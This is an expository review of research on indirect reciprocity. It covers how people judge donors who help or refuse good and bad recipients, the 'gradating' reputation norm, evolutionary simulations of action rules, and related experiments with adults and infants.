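Simple Standing and Stern Judging both approve of refusing a bad recipient, while image scoring condemns it. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) found that people neither approve of it nor condemn it, based on three studies of 200 Japanese adults each. The donor was a restaurant worker whose colleague wanted someone to take over a night shift, a resident whose neighbour wanted personal advice, or a player in a giving game. Participants knew whether the recipient was good or bad but nothing about the donor. They rated the donor on three statements, for a total between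 3 and 15. The table shows the median ratings.

| Donor's action | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The median rating for refusing to help a bad recipient was exactly the midpoint of the scale in all three studies. The ratings had a single peak in the middle. If some participants had approved of the refusal and others had condemned it, there would have been two peaks.

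A middle rating could mean that the refusal makes any donor neutral, or that it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Because participants knew nothing about the donor, the rating would be the same in either case.

### What changes when the donor has a reputation

Hitoshi Yamamoto, Isamu Okada and Takahisa Suzuki distinguished these two possibilities in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* by also varying the donor's reputation. They wrote 18 versions of the night-shift story, one for each combination of two actions, three donor reputations and three recipient reputations (good, neutral or bad). They collected 1,850 responses from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, about 100 per version, and each participant read only one version.

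In one version, Alice works hard, always covers for colleagues and is popular. Bob rarely covers for anyone, even when he has time, and is unpopular. Bob asks Alice to take his shift so that he can go to a concert, and she declines although she is free. Participants then rated how reliable, likeable and approachable Alice was, each on a five-point scale. For a neutral reputation, the story left out any description, and in a separate check participants rated such recipients as neutral.

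The researchers classified each of the 18 sets of ratings as good if the ratings clustered at the top of the scale, bad if they clustered at the bottom, and neutral if they peaked in the middle.

| Donor's reputation before | Helps anyone | Refuses a good or neutral recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | neutral | good |
| Neutral | good | bad | neutral |
| Bad | neutral | bad | bad |

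Helping raises the donor's reputation by one level, unless it is already at the top. Refusing to help lowers it by one level, unless it is already at the bottom, but refusing to help a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. The researchers call this norm "gradating".

It is a third-order norm because the judgment depends on the donor's own reputation as well as on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. If three people with different reputations all refuse to cover for Bob, one is judged good, one neutral and one bad.

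The researchers describe the norm as an extension of L1. With only two reputation levels, it makes every donor who helps good, makes every donor who refuses a good recipient bad, and leaves donors who refuse a bad recipient as they were, which matches all eight of L1's verdicts. Staying also ignores refusals to help bad people, but it ignores help given to them too, whereas these participants gave credit for it. L1 was among the most successful norms in simulations with private opinions, so people may already judge in a way that copes well with disagreement.

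The ratings are weaker evidence for a third-order norm than they appear, because participants rated Alice rather than what she did. Someone who has just read that everybody likes Alice may call her likeable whatever she does to Bob. People would give the same ratings if they judged an act the same way whoever the donor was, and then added this judgement to their earlier opinion of the donor. Her new reputation would still depend on her old one, but this wouldn't show that people hold good and bad donors to different standards.

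Nobody rated Alice both before and after her decision, so the steps come from comparing the reputation in the story with participants' later ratings. Some steps are impossible to see at the ends of a five-point scale, where a good donor who helps may have become even better liked, or a bad donor who refuses even less liked. The researchers point out this problem and say that sorting the ratings into three levels loses detail. The stories were also hypothetical, and nearly all the participants were Japanese, so it is unclear whether people elsewhere, or people with something to lose, would judge the same way.

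### Whether the norm could sustain cooperation

The same paper examines which action rules would survive if everyone judged by this norm. Donors consider only the recipient's level, so there are again eight action rules. Reputations are public and observers make no mistakes.

If donors never fail to help when they intend to, the only evolutionarily stable rule of the eight is to help neutral people and refuse everybody else. Under this rule, donors move up a level after meeting a neutral recipient, move down after meeting a good one and stay where they are after meeting a bad one. These movements balance when a third of the population is at each level, so donors help in only a third of encounters. A more generous person who also helps good people never moves down, so they soon become good and nobody helps them.

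The researchers then added two sources of disturbance. Donors failed to help with probability e, and newcomers with random action rules kept arriving at a rate μ. With b = 3, c = 1 and both rates at 2 per cent, the simulated population went through four phases:

1. Defectors spread and drove out most of the generous rules.
2. Donors who help only neutral people took over, and cooperation rose to about a third.
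3. Donors who help only good people could spread among them because both groups earn the same. Once they were the more numerous group, they suddenly took over.
4. Donors who help both good and neutral people then spread quickly, and cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The last group benefits from the third phase because a good reputation has become valuable again, and people who refuse only bad recipients nearly always have one. But the population doesn't always reach the third phase. With e at 5 per cent and μ at 1 per cent, it stayed in the second, with cooperation at about a third. With both rates at 3 per cent, the generous rule won from each of eight starting populations in which everyone followed a single rule.

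Without errors, the generous rule isn't evolutionarily stable, because unconditional helpers earn just as much. In the simulations, the constant arrival of defectors kept unconditional helpers rare.

The list of eight rules also omits strategies that depend on the donor's own level, although people usually have some idea of their own reputation. One such strategy, Self, refuses when its own reputation is good and helps otherwise. It is a serious competitor because it can exploit the neutral level here, as it does under three-level image scoring. With b = 3, c = 1 and e = 2 per cent, the norm's updating rule implies that a single Self player among generous donors would earn about 2.41 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, while the others would earn 1.96. The simulations show that cooperation can survive under this norm when donors consider only the recipient's reputation, but it probably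 would not survive if they also considered their own.

### Whether people act on what they know

Early evidence suggested that people do not act on the context. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) studied 23 groups of seven people. One player in each group had secret instructions never to help, so the others had good reason to refuse that player. Simple Standing excuses such a refusal, but image scoring does not.

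Over 16 rounds, participants refused donors who had turned this player down almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than Simple Standing predicts. These donors also made up for their refusals by being more generous to others, which would have been pointless if they had expected to be excused. Twelve of the groups saw information about the context on screen and eleven did not, but this made no obvious difference. This was probably because everyone had watched all the earlier decisions anyway, as Manfred Milinski explains in his later review, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*.

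Milinski and colleagues suggest that Simple Standing demands too much memory. The review adds that one gap in the history can make it impossible to tell whether a refusal was justified, whereas a long record of helping is still informative with a few gaps. Like the economists' objection to Simple Standing, this doesn't apply if people can look up a label.

In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) gave participants less to remember. In their experiment, 192 American students played 14 rounds and never met the same person twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew the recipient's last action, and some also knew the last action of the person it affected. At both costs, donors with the most information helped most often. The table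 shows how often they helped each kind of recipient.

| What the recipient last did | Cost $0.25 | Cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

The context made a difference in the expected direction in every comparison, but no difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The recipient's own action mattered more. Donors who saw the context helped 80 per cent of people who had helped, compared with 60 per cent when donors saw only the last action. They did not help people who had refused much more often.

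Participants in the study by Swakman and colleagues responded more strongly. Donors who looked up the reason for a refusal were much more likely to help if the recipient had refused a selfish person than if they had refused a helpful one. The context of an act of help had a smaller effect. But participants differed widely. The researchers could classify 131 of the 160, and the most common type considered only what the recipient had done. These people helped 4 per cent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 per cent of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority also used the context, all but one of them to excuse or condemn refusals and the other to judge acts of help.

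A few participants responded to their own record instead. They helped 60 per cent of the time if they had refused in both of their last two turns as donor, but only 15 per cent if they had helped in both. This resembles the Self strategy, so the threat that strategy poses to a norm with several levels is not just theoretical.

Making the context available did not clearly increase cooperation. Donors helped in 60 per cent of encounters when the context was free, 51 per cent when it had a price and 48 per cent when it was unavailable, but with so few groups these differences could be due to chance. Helping also created little value in this game, because b was only 1.25 times c.

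Okada and colleagues found that people sometimes look up information and then ignore it. When students first saw that a recipient had helped someone, that person's record had no significant effect on their decision. Students who first saw that the recipient had refused to help were significantly less likely to help if the person refused had been helpful. Some students looked at the other person's record first. If that record was bad, it made no significant difference whether the recipient had helped or refused them. Okada and colleagues compare this last result to Staying, but it rests on only 254 decisions.

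The students had no financial reason to consider the context, because their co-players were computer programs, most of which responded only to how often the student had helped. The students considered it anyway, which suggests that they already had the habit before the experiment.

### Helping a bad person

L1 and Stern Judging differ on three acts: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help a bad recipient. The first is the most useful test, because most donors in a cooperative community are good and because the judgment of this act largely determines how far a disagreement spreads. The donor is judged good under L1 and Simple Standing but bad under Stern Judging. If people judge the donor good, that is evidence against Stern Judging, but it doesn't show that they use the donor's own reputation.

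Participants in the 18-version experiment rated a good donor who helped a bad person as good. That fits L1, but it may partly reflect the favourable description they had just read. Ratings of the other donors are clearer evidence, because neutral donors who helped a bad person rose to good and bad donors who did so rose to neutral. Under Stern Judging, neither should have gained. In the 2020 studies, donors who helped a bad person also scored well above the midpoint.

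The behaviour of Bolton and colleagues' participants supports the same conclusion. Under Stern Judging, people who refused to help a refuser deserve help, and people who helped one don't. Yet donors were more likely to help those who had helped a refuser than those who had refused one, by 80 to 75 per cent at one cost of helping and 49 to 32 per cent at the other.

People seem to think slightly less of donors who help a bad recipient. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 Japanese participants to rate 16 donors in a giving game from 0 to 100. Donors who had helped a bad recipient scored about 4 points lower than those who had helped a good one, while donors who had refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who had refused a bad one.

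Tateishi and Imada expected people to pay more attention to the context within their own group. They divided participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation mattered about 6 points more when both people belonged to the participant's group than when both belonged to the other group. Among donors who refused, group membership made no clear difference. People thus move a little towards Stern Judging when they judge their own group, but a difference of a few points is far from treating someone who helps a bad recipient as bad.

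People's judgments may also depend on what they are asked. Tateishi and Imada describe an earlier study by Mashima and Takahashi in which participants considered helping a bad person more generous than helping a good one, but less appropriate. Participants were also less willing to cooperate with someone who had helped a bad person.

Ratings are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would donate to each donor. Participants were more willing to donate to those who had refused a good recipient than to those who had refused a bad one, even though they rated the latter more favourably. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who had given in all five previous rounds. No money depended on the answers, so the result needs a test with real donations.

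Experiments with infants seem to favour Stern Judging instead. *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants* (Hamlin, 2014) describes a 2011 study in which infants watched one puppet help another open a box and a third slam it shut. The helper or the hinderer then dropped a ball, which one new puppet gave back and another stole. Infants aged 8 and 19 months tended to reach for the giver if the ball belonged to the helper, but for the thief if it belonged to the hinderer. Five-month-olds preferred the giver in both cases. Hamlin repeated the study with 55 infants aged about four and a half months, showing them the box scenes many more times, and they chose as the older infants had. The five-month-olds may therefore have had trouble remembering who had done what.

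These choices don't correspond exactly to verdicts in a donation game. Stealing a ball is an attack rather than a refusal to help, and an infant who must choose between two puppets can't indicate that both are acceptable. The giver and the thief were also strangers to the infants, so the experiment didn't test how infants would judge someone they already liked.

*Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* reports Meristo and Surian's finding that infants looked longer when someone rewarded a puppet that had shared strawberries unfairly than when someone rewarded one that had shared them fairly. The infants may have found this surprising without disapproving of it.

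It is also uncertain how reliably infants prefer helpers. In the original version of the box scene, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to reproduce this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated another early experiment with advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

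*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) finds a preference for helpers, measured by where infants look rather than what they reach for. The study used a ball scene, which may produce a stronger effect than the box scene. But the infants could not reliably judge puppets that sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. If infants have trouble forming an opinion of an inconsistent puppet, their choices are weak evidence of how they would judge someone who helps that puppet.
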